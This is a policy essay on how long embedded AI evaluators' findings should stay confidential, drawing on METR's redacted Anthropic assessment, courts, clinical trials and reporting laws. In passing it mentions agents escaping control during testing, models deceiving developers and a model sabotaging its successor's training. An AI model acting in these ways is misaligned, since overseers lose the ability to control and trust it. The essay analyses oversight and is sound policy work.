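METR published its conclusions on 5 November:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.
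- Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.
- AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.
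- METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, because its view had changed several times as it received more information.

The findings were serious, and Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public that month, but it had no power to stop METR from publishing them. It could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose only two things about the removals: that Anthropic had made them, and whether the findings depended on what was missing.

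METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data METR had seen. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, METR added a table of the key evidence showing which items it could discuss. The table was hard to write because METR couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing the redacted information.

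METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. A trustworthy summary might have been enough if the evidence had been clear, but other experts may interpret ambiguous evidence differently if they can see it for themselves.

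The redactions also affected which evidence the public heard about. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little thought and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. But METR was allowed to publish the estimate, while the stronger evidence was redacted, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed the estimate among the key takeaways.

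Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

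The roadmap argument is plausible, since a method that doubles one company's speed would be very useful to its competitors. But outsiders cannot test it, because the facts that would help rivals most are also the ones Anthropic has the strongest commercial reasons to protect. It would make the same redactions whether it cared about safety or only about money. The argument could also justify withholding almost any evidence about how an AI company works. One way around this is to show someone the full report without publishing it. Thezvi suggests that the US Congress should obtain it, by subpoena if necessary.

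McCandlish added that this assessment had begun well before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The narrow categories Anthropic announced in October therefore did not apply. It is unclear whether they would have let METR publish more.

On the same day METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, after reading both the public version and a private one. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, METR found that the public version understated the acceleration under way. Inside access let METR tell readers, even under heavy redaction, that the company's public account was misleading and in which direction, without publishing the private version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a review of Anthropic's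 February report, was more limited and did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

### Is delay, redaction or withdrawal the larger obstacle?

METR has given start and end dates for three of these exercises:

| Exercise | Start | End | Published | Days from end to publication | Days from start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 February 2026 | 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 64 | 92 |
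| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | 21 July 2026 | 11 August 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 72 | 93 |
| Assessment of Anthropic | 12 August 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 7 | 85 |

All three would have met a 90-day deadline that started when the exercise ended. Anthropic's seven-day lag is probably misleading, since METR may have submitted its report and negotiated the redactions before 29 October. Measured from the first day of the exercise, the three took almost the same time. A software deadline starts when the vendor receives the report, and METR hasn't given that date for any of the three.

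A delay of two or three months still matters when AI improves this quickly. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in 90 days as it used to make in about 170. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report went uncorrected for at least 66 days before METR's review came out. Anyone who relied on the report in September, when politicians and executives were arguing about whether to slow AI development, had an estimate that was too low.

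But redaction did more damage than delay in these cases. A delay ends when the evaluator publishes, while the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report is still missing, as are most of the 61 pages on OpenAI's monitoring. A 90-day deadline would have changed this only if it had also applied to the redacted material.

Withdrawal is harder to assess. No company is known to have left an exercise to suppress a finding, but METR allowed companies to leave the Frontier Risk Report silently, so a withdrawal would have looked the same as never having taken part. The published reports are also a biased sample, because a company is more likely to complete an exercise that makes it look competent. The exercises that would have produced the worst findings are therefore the most likely to be missing.

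The possibility of losing access also affects the reports that do come out, even when no developer makes a threat. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR, for example, says it adjusted its standards for contesting redactions to preserve its relationships.

Redaction is therefore the largest obstacle visible to outsiders, though silent withdrawal may be a larger one. Silent withdrawal would be easier to fix, at least in principle. A contract could let the evaluator announce that a company had left, without giving the reason or revealing anything confidential. The company would then lose some credibility by leaving. METR seems to have offered not to disclose withdrawals because it feared that companies would otherwise be less willing to take part, and it may have been right in early 2026. That argument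 is weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to give evaluators access.

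## Can a deadline bind a developer that controls access to its models?

The deadlines set by Google's Project Zero work because vendors have little power over the team. Its researchers can download a browser or buy a phone, study it without asking anyone, and publish what they find. When Microsoft asked for two more days in January 2015, Google published anyway, which gave other vendors good reason to expect it to enforce later deadlines. Someone who evaluates an unreleased AI model is in a weaker position because the developer grants her access, can revoke it, and usually has her sign a confidentiality agreement.

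### When is the threat to publish credible?

Game theorists call a threat credible if the person who made it would still want to carry it out when the time came. A simple game shows how model access and contracts affect whether a threat is credible. The numbers are invented, and a point could stand for money or something equally valuable, such as reputation.

A finder reports a flaw to a vendor and sets a 90-day deadline.

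- Fixing the flaw in time costs the vendor 40 points.
- If the vendor does nothing and the finder publishes, the vendor loses 100 points.
- If the vendor does nothing and the finder keeps quiet, the vendor loses 10.
- The finder gains 30 points by publishing, because she gets credit for the discovery and people take her next deadline seriously. She gains nothing by keeping quiet.

On day 90 the finder publishes, because publishing gains it 30 and staying silent gains it nothing. The vendor expects this, so it acts beforehand and loses 40 instead of 100. Acting can be better even if the vendor is unsure that the finder will publish. If the chance of publication is *p*, doing nothing loses the vendor 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 40 whenever *p* is above one third.

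Suppose the finder is an evaluator working inside a developer. If she publishes without permission, the developer ends her access, and she loses 50 points because she wanted to test its next models. It also sues her for breach of contract, and she loses another 40. Publishing would leave her 60 points worse off (30 − 50 − 40), so she keeps quiet. The developer also expects this, so it does nothing.

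| Evaluator's position | Her gain from publishing on day 90 | What she does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has her own copy of the product | 30 | Publishes | Fixes the problem |
| Needs access, and the contract forbids publication | −60 | Keeps quiet | Nothing |
| Needs no further access, but the contract forbids publication | −10 | Keeps quiet | Nothing |
| Needs access, and the contract allows publication after 90 days | −20 | Keeps quiet | Nothing |
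| The contract allows publication and guarantees her access for a fixed term | 30 | Publishes | Fixes the problem |

In the fourth row, the evaluator has a legal right to publish, but the developer can still punish her for using it, so a publication clause alone may not solve the problem.

The game leaves out some things that help the evaluator. If she thought lives were at stake, publishing might be worth 100 points to her, and she would do it despite losing 90. So even a deadline she can't enforce puts some pressure on the developer over the gravest findings, but little over moderately serious ones, which are probably more common. A developer that cuts off an evaluator's access just after an unfavourable report also looks bad, and if the damage to its reputation is large enough, its threat to do so isn't credible.

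### What courts have done to finders' timetables

Even researchers who need no access can lose control of the date, because a company may persuade a court to stop them.

Megamos Crypto is the security system in a chip that many car makers built into their keys, so that the engine starts only when the right key is present. Roel Verdult and Baris Ege of Radboud University and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham found weaknesses in it. SOLV quotes them as saying they notified the chip's manufacturer in November 2012. Bitdefender identifies the manufacturer as the Swiss firm EM Microelectronic and says the researchers told Volkswagen directly in May 2013. The researchers planned to present their paper that August, about nine months after the first notice, at a conference run by the computing association USENIX.

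On 25 June 2013 the High Court in London granted Volkswagen an interim injunction, an order that applies until a full trial. The paper would have revealed the chip's secret algorithm, which the researchers had worked out from a program they found on the internet. The judge, Colin Birss, was suspicious of the program's origin, and he gave more weight to the security of millions of cars than to academic free speech. Radboud University maintained that the paper relied on public information and did not explain how to steal a car easily. According to Dark Reading's *How To Hack A Porsche Research Muffled*, an attacker would have needed about two days of computing for each car. The program had been online since 2009, so thieves had had four years to make the same discovery.

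In 2013 Verdult gave a talk that left out the technical core of *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, his paper with Garcia and Ege. In place of the paper, the three published a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone can calculate from the full text but that reveals nothing about the contents. The hash let them prove later that they had not changed the paper. They presented it on 12 August 2015, 778 days after the injunction. The order had covered key sections, according to the foreword by USENIX, but the researchers removed only one sentence.

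The Boston transit case was much shorter. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to describe weaknesses in the city's fare cards at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2008. The transit authority sued on 8 August, complaining that the students had not given it enough information or time to correct the flaws. A judge granted a temporary restraining order the next day. The students attended the conference but did not give their talk. On 19 August another judge refused to extend the order.

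The order lasted ten days, which included the date of the talk. The information still became public, because the organisers had already distributed the slides and the authority's lawsuit put the students' material on the court's public website. A month earlier, a Dutch court had refused to stop Radboud researchers from publishing an article about the kind of chip used in Boston's cards, stressing the importance of publishing scientific results in a democratic society.

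None of these researchers had promised the company anything. The London court was troubled that the Megamos algorithm might have come from somebody's breach of confidence. An embedded evaluator is in a weaker legal position, because she receives all her information in confidence and has agreed to protect it. A court would probably be more willing to stop her from publishing, and if she waited for its decision, even a short order could last beyond the week in which her findings mattered.

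### Sponsors who may delay but not veto

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A drug company pays for a study and supplies the drug and much of the information. The researchers need the company's cooperation, but the company may not like the results.

In 1987 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, signed a contract with the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, to compare it with cheaper versions. The contract forbade publication without the company's written consent. She found that the cheaper drugs worked equally well. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted her paper, but she withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before publication, because the company threatened to sue and the university would not defend her. The paper came out in April 1997, about seven years after she finished the study.

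Universities now usually refuse such clauses. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005), in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, surveyed 107 American medical schools. More than 85% would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish results. Leading medical journals had announced in 2001 that they would not publish studies whose sponsors had that kind of control. Companies wanted their trials in those journals, so they had a reason to accept the universities' terms.

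Research sponsors can usually delay publication for a limited time but cannot block it. They commonly have 30 to 60 days to review a manuscript, and another 30 to 90 if they want to file a patent application first. The Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement, a standard contract that many American universities and companies use, allows 30 days and then up to 60 more, for a maximum of 90 days, the same as Project Zero's disclosure deadline.

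A sponsor can ask the researcher to remove its confidential information, but many contracts exclude the study's results from what counts as confidential. This clause would be very useful in AI evaluation, because without it a company could get around the ban on vetoes by calling the findings confidential. Anthropic's redactions of METR's November report show how much a company can remove without a veto.

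Sponsors have found several ways around these rules:

- **Keeping the data.** In a trial with many hospitals, each hospital may hold only its own results. Immune Response, a company testing an HIV treatment, withheld some data from the researchers in 2000 and sought millions of dollars in damages when they published anyway.
- **Waiting for the joint paper.** Contracts often forbid individual hospitals from publishing before the whole group does, typically for 12 to 18 months after the trial ends.
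- **Ending the study.** Apotex stopped Nancy Olivieri's trials of a blood-disorder drug in Toronto in 1996 after she became worried about its effects, and warned her of legal action if she told patients.
- **Leaving the terms out of the paper.** Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006), in *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, examined 44 Danish trials approved in 1994 and 1995. In half of them the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and none of the published articles mentioned any such restriction.

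AI developers could use all four. They keep the data on their own computers, can end an evaluation, and can let one company's slow approval delay a joint report. Evaluators are doing better on openness than medical researchers did in the 1990s. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own conditions publicly an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

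A drug company has to run trials to get its drug approved, but no regulator requires an AI developer to hire METR before using a model internally. Evaluators therefore can't insist on terms the way a medical school running a drug trial can.

### Who could enforce a date?

A contract is the simplest way to bind the developer. It could give the evaluator the right to publish after a fixed number of days, guarantee her access for a set term, and let her announce that the developer had ended the work early. In the game, the first two terms change the payoff from −60 to 30. She would still depend on getting the next contract, so the guaranteed term would have to be long enough that losing the renewal seemed a distant worry.

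An evaluator could give up control over publication by depositing her conclusions with an independent coordinator on the first day, with an instruction to publish on day 90. The developer would then gain nothing by threatening her on day 89. It could still refuse to work with her again, but if every reputable evaluator used the same coordinator, it would have no friendlier reputable evaluator to turn to. The developer would have to agree to the deposit in the contract, so this helps only once someone has persuaded it to accept a deadline.

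OpenAI has accepted something a little like a deposit of findings. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about redactions. The committee will therefore know what OpenAI removed, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees the company, and the announcement mentions no duty to publish. Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the agreement forbids it to publish those results. The announcement gives no end date for that ban.

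### Reporting deadlines in law

Governments can set a deadline without the developer's consent, and several have. These deadlines bind the developer, but most of the reports go to officials.

| Law | What starts the period | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
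| The same law, on models used internally | Regular reporting | Every three months, unless the developer and the state arrange another schedule | The Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state, through a new office in its Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, with reporting since 11 September 2026 | A manufacturer learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, or of a severe security incident | A warning within 24 hours, details within 72, and a final report later | A national security-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

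The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring public disclosure, because the manufacturer must also inform affected users. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The law covers products with digital parts, such as phones, routers and software that people install, so it would apply more readily to a product built around a model than to a model that never leaves the company.

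California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Developers' quarterly reports are more relevant to unreleased models because they summarise the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they are also confidential.

All these periods start with an event the company knows about. An evaluator's finding that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers is not an incident, so the developer has nothing to report. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes from a test without hurting anyone may not qualify.

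SB 53 has a sensible rule on redaction. A developer that removes something from a safety document it has to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If the same rule applied to evaluators' reports, a regulator could later check whether information removed as a trade secret really was one.

A legal deadline can also fail if nobody enforces it. Since 2017 American regulations have required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public website within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 64% had posted results, on time or late. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any.

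California's case against OpenAI suggests that a regulator can uncover incidents a developer has not made public. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued the company 47 days later over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

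Bonta sued under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which set no reporting deadline. The incidents became public because an official chose to investigate, and he might not have done so if the summer had been less eventful.

### Audits the developer can't refuse

A legally required audit, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, removes the developer's choice of whether outsiders examine it. That changes the evaluator's position more than any publication clause does, because the developer can no longer avoid outside examination by ending the evaluator's access. The developer can still influence the result if it picks and pays the auditor.

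Financial auditing offers a model. A listed American company has to publish its auditor's opinion every year by a fixed date, while the auditor's working papers stay private. If the auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce this within four business days and state whether the two had disagreed about the accounts. The former auditor then states in a public letter whether the company's statement is correct. A company can still get rid of an inconvenient auditor, but it has to disclose the change, whereas the companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could have dropped their evaluator without telling the public.

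The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has nothing comparable. It is a one-page voluntary document that no court can enforce, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Reuters. It may still have had some influence, since OpenAI announced its four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. But without rules on who publishes what, a developer can meet its commitments with an assessment whose results hardly anyone sees.

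### The dismissals at OpenAI

If an evaluator can't publish, an employee might speak instead. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company was looking for the source of a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had described a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their phones and found that some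 of them had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had helped METR study the records of the attack. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article. Their cases also differ:

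- Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni had been urging companies not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. He says he showed Greenblatt a proposal with the company's secrets removed, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.
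- Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had needed the access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and reported it herself when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

So only Korbak's dismissal was, by his own account, about METR. Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. A company may have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees. Some commentary assumed the worst. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thought OpenAI's history made scepticism reasonable, but accepted that the reasons might turn out to be good.

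In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues argued that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being worked out while they were conducting it, and that staff could no longer tell what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. An OpenAI research leader told staff the company "strongly agreed" with their recommendations. In November OpenAI announced further work with METR, which partly addressed their concern about METR, but the three considered the new terms a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access.

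Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the case makes it harder for evaluators to get information from staff. An engineer deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a skipped test now has to consider that three people who worked with outsiders lost their jobs, and that she may not know exactly which conversations the company permits.

SB 53 would only partly protect a safety employee who disclosed a finding. It forbids developers from punishing safety staff for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. It doesn't cover disclosures to METR, a newspaper or the general public. The law also sets no date by which the attorney general must act on a report. Protected disclosure can therefore get information to an official who has the power to investigate, but it doesn't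 enforce an evaluator's deadline. Extending the protection to disclosures made to accredited evaluators would be a fairly small change that would help those evaluators a good deal.

### Would developers invite fewer evaluators?

Developers decide whether to invite evaluators, and a binding deadline may discourage them from doing so. This is the most serious practical objection to binding deadlines, and METR and Redwood had the same worry when they wrote their Hugging Face report.

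The game can include the developer's decision to invite an evaluator. Suppose that an evaluation is worth 50 points to a developer, because customers trust it more and its engineers get useful advice. With probability *q*, the evaluator finds something embarrassing that nobody can fix, such as a skipped test, and the developer loses 100 points if the finding is published. If the developer can keep the finding quiet, it loses only 10, so it will always invite the evaluator, since 10*q* is never more than 50. If the evaluator has a binding right to publish, the developer will invite her only if 100*q* is less than 50, which means only if it thinks *q* is below one half.

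The deadline would drive away the developers with the most to hide. Those developers would also lose private advice, which can be useful, as OpenAI's patches after the monitoring pilot suggest.

One reply is that the public would not have learned much from the evaluations lost this way. If developers can suppress embarrassing findings, careful and careless companies can both produce clean reports, and readers can't tell the companies apart. A binding deadline would lead to fewer reports, but readers could learn more from a clean one.

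A developer could also come to lose more by refusing. If customers, investors or officials took a refusal as a bad sign and the developer lost 30 points as a result, it would accept any *q* below 0.8. Something like this seems to have happened in the autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic gave up its veto over established evaluators and OpenAI signed up four assessors, so evaluators got better terms and more invitations at the same time. But public alarm probably caused both changes, and they may not last once it fades.

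The evidence from medicine is mixed. Drug companies went on paying for university trials after universities and journals rejected vetoes over publication, but they could also take trials elsewhere. *Uneasy Alliance* (Bodenheimer, 2000) reported that academic medical centres' share of the industry's spending on clinical trials fell from 80% in 1991 to 40% in 1998. Commercial firms took much of the rest, mainly because they were faster and cheaper, though they were also unlikely to insist on publishing. The journals announced their rule after this shift, so it can't have been the cause, but the shift shows how easily a sponsor can change partners.

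AI developers choose who evaluates them, so they can also look for an evaluator with favorable terms. The medical schools responded to this problem by insisting on much the same terms, so a company that wanted to work with a respected university had to accept publication. AI evaluators are starting to do this. Transluce will describe its conditions at OpenAI using the AI Evaluator Forum's common standard for minimum operating conditions. A publication date would be more likely to survive negotiation if it were in such a standard than if each evaluator had to ask for it alone.

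A developer that can't stop publication may still restrict what the evaluator examines, as OpenAI does with Apollo's interviews. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. A disclosure deadline doesn't help if nobody had the access needed to make the finding. Statutory audits would therefore do more than contracts to produce evidence about a developer's conduct, provided the law also specified what the auditor may examine.

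## How long should confidentiality last, and what should be published when it ends?

Even if a law or contract bound a developer to a disclosure date, the parties would still have to agree on how long the embargo lasts, what starts it and how much to publish when it ends. People who find software vulnerabilities worked this out by trial and error over more than 20 years. AI evaluators have only started, and most of their proposals concern who controls a report rather than when it must be published.

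### Proposals with a time limit

The most detailed proposal comes mainly from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that embedded evaluators publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer would see each report first and have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions in narrow categories. They want frequent reports because findings go out of date as developers change their models and safeguards. They also note that quarterly reports would match the default schedule for reports on internal use under California's SB 53.

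A quarterly schedule works like a loose disclosure deadline. A finding would wait up to about 90 days for the next report, or about 45 on average if findings arrive at random times. But if a developer disputes a finding in the last week of a quarter, the evaluator might hold it for the next report to avoid delaying the whole current one, which would give the developer another three months. A separate deadline for each finding would prevent this.

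Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the evaluator could still reveal the purpose and dates of the work. They think this might persuade more developers to take part, but they would prefer a guarantee that developers can't block publication. They suggest that evaluators could give developers a period to fix each problem and then check the result. Unlike Project Zero, they don't make the end of that period a publication date.

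Other proposals are less specific about timing. The coordination centre that Longpre and his co-authors propose would set a confidentiality period for each sensitive flaw, but they suggest no standard length. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, publishes its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so in practice the date depends on the developer's plans. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations in a standard form, evaluators would state how much time passed between running a test and releasing the results, and who saw the results at each stage. This would show readers how long an embargo had lasted but would not shorten it.

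Nobody seems to have published a proposal for redactions that expire, even though AI companies' secrets probably lose their value faster than most. OpenAI, for example, seems to have cared less about secrets of models it was retiring. It asked Carlini's team to withhold the size of its GPT-3.5 models, but the team published the sizes of the models being retired.

### How much changes in 90 days?

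One common measure of AI progress is the task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest tasks that a model completes about half the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. With a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, it grows by two thirds in 90 days.

Suppose a developer's best model has a task horizon of 10 hours on the day an evaluator reports a finding. The table shows the horizon of the developer's best model when the embargo ends, for three rates of progress.

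| Embargo | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 10.4 hours | 10.8 hours | 11.7 hours |
| 30 days | 11.9 hours | 14.1 hours | 19.8 hours |
| 45 days | 12.9 hours | 16.7 hours | 27.8 hours |
| 90 days | 16.7 hours | 27.8 hours | 77.3 hours |

At the four-month rate, a one-week embargo makes almost no difference and a 30-day embargo makes a modest difference. After 90 days, the public reads about a model well behind the one its developer is using by then. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that the median model stays at the top for about seven weeks. If an evaluator reported a finding on the day a model took the lead, a 45-day embargo would typically end a few days before another model overtook it, and a 90-day embargo would end about 41 days after.

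How much a delay in publication matters depends on the finding. If a company skipped a safety test in February, that is still true in May. A measurement of a dangerous capability becomes an underestimate as models improve, which makes it more urgent. A report of bad behaviour may not apply to the next model, and readers can't tell unless the evaluator has tested that model too.

The main harm from delay is that people have to make decisions without the finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions about developing AI. The decision to release a model often comes within weeks of the first outside test. According to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the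 model 28 days later, on 7 August. A 30-day embargo would have ended after the release even if METR had reported a serious problem on the first day. Releasing a model should therefore end the embargo on the evaluator's conclusions about it.

Rapid progress also weakens the developer's case for secrecy, because a rival with a better model has less to learn from the details of the old one. This is less true of training methods, which a rival might still want to copy a year later.

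If progress inside a developer became faster, as METR believes it has at Anthropic, more would change during an embargo of fixed length. To limit growth during the embargo to two thirds, a 90-day deadline would have to fall to 45 days if progress were twice as fast, about three weeks if it were four times as fast, and nine days if it were ten times as fast. But engineers and lawyers can't check a report ten times faster just because the models are improving. A shorter embargo would also save little time if the evaluation took about 11 weeks, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did.

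Confidentiality could end after 90 days or on the day the developer starts using a more capable model internally, whichever comes first. The parties would then argue about what counts as more capable, especially if the developer produced a new version every week. Publishing the conclusion quickly and the evidence later would be simpler, since a one-page conclusion takes much less time to check than 100 pages of evidence.

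### When should the disclosure period start?

Suppose a developer begins using a model internally on 1 February 2027. An embedded evaluator first sees the model disobey an instruction on 1 March and reports this to the developer in writing on 15 March. The developer releases the model on 1 June. The end date of a 90-day embargo depends on which of these events starts it, and each choice gives somebody a way to move that date.

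| Starting event | End of the embargo | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use, 1 February | 2 May | The developer calls early use "testing", or calls each version a new model |
| First observation, 1 March | 30 May | The evaluator chooses which observation counts |
| Report to the developer, 15 March | 13 June | The evaluator delays the report, or the developer withholds records the evaluator needs to write it |
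| Release, 1 June | 30 August | The developer postpones the release or never releases the model |

Release is the worst event to start the confidentiality period from. A developer that kept a model for its own use would have an open-ended embargo, and one that offered it to a few selected partners could say that this didn't count as release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. For example, a model working against its developer might tamper with the training of its successor.

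Starting the embargo at first internal use would give developers a reason to invite evaluators early. But if an evaluator found a problem on day 100, the embargo would be over, and the developer would have no time to check the finding or fix the problem. Outsiders would also have to trust the developer about the starting date. Charnock and colleagues note the same problem with reviews that begin when something changes inside a company, because often only the developer can see the change.

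Counting from first observation is fair in theory, but the date is hard to pin down. An odd transcript on 1 March may be the evaluator's own mistake, and the evaluator may not be confident of the finding until April. An evaluator could also notice the problem on 1 March and not tell the developer until 25 May, leaving it five days to respond. Dated notes would help, and the evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of them on the day it wrote them, as the Megamos researchers did with their paper. *Evaluation Cards* recommends commitments of this kind for material that has to stay private. The hash would prove that the notes existed by that day, but not that the evaluator had noticed nothing earlier.

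The embargo should start when the evaluator reports the finding to the developer, which is also the usual starting point in software. An evaluator may still delay its report, perhaps by treating a finding as preliminary to please the developer. The developer can also cause delays by handing over incomplete records, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation. To limit these delays, the first written report should start the embargo even if the report is incomplete, and new evidence should not restart it. The evaluator should also publish the date of its first observation, so that readers can see any delay in reporting.

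For a model close to release, it matters little when the 90 days start. By the dates miclchen collected for GPT-5, 90 days would have ended on 8 October 2025 if counted from when METR first received the model, on 30 October if counted from METR's preliminary results, and on 5 November if counted from the release. For a model that the developer keeps to itself, the choice of start could decide whether the public ever learns of the finding.

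### Publishing in layers

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary report and a detailed report. They treat these as alternatives, but an evaluator could also move through them in order, starting with the least sensitive information. The table divides a finding into five layers.

| Layer | Contents | Should it have a date? |
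|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer, the evaluator, the broad kind of finding, and the dates of the report and the deadline | Yes, within about a week |
| Conclusion | What the evaluator found and how confident it is | Yes, as early as possible |
| Method | The tests, the access the evaluator had and the limits of its work | Yes, with the conclusion, except for questions still in use |
| Evidence | Logs, transcripts and internal data | Yes, but later, with redactions that expire |
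| Hazardous details | Information that would help somebody cause serious harm | Only if the danger will pass |

*Notice.* When Willis introduced Project Zero's early notices, he argued that they would not help attackers because they contain no technical details. He also hoped that by 2025 nobody would find the existence of a vulnerability surprising or alarming. A notice about AI is more likely to cause alarm, because findings about unreleased models are still rare, and it might reveal that the model exists. But it would prevent a developer from withdrawing silently after an evaluator had reported something. The notice should give a date for the conclusion, because a bare statement that a review took place could create what Charnock and colleagues call "a false sense of security".

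The conclusion of a safety evaluation usually tells attackers little, and it is the part that customers and regulators most need. Developers may also press evaluators to leave something out. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that did no harm but revealed an important weakness. If the publication date is fixed, developers can still argue for leaving something out, but the argument won't delay publication.

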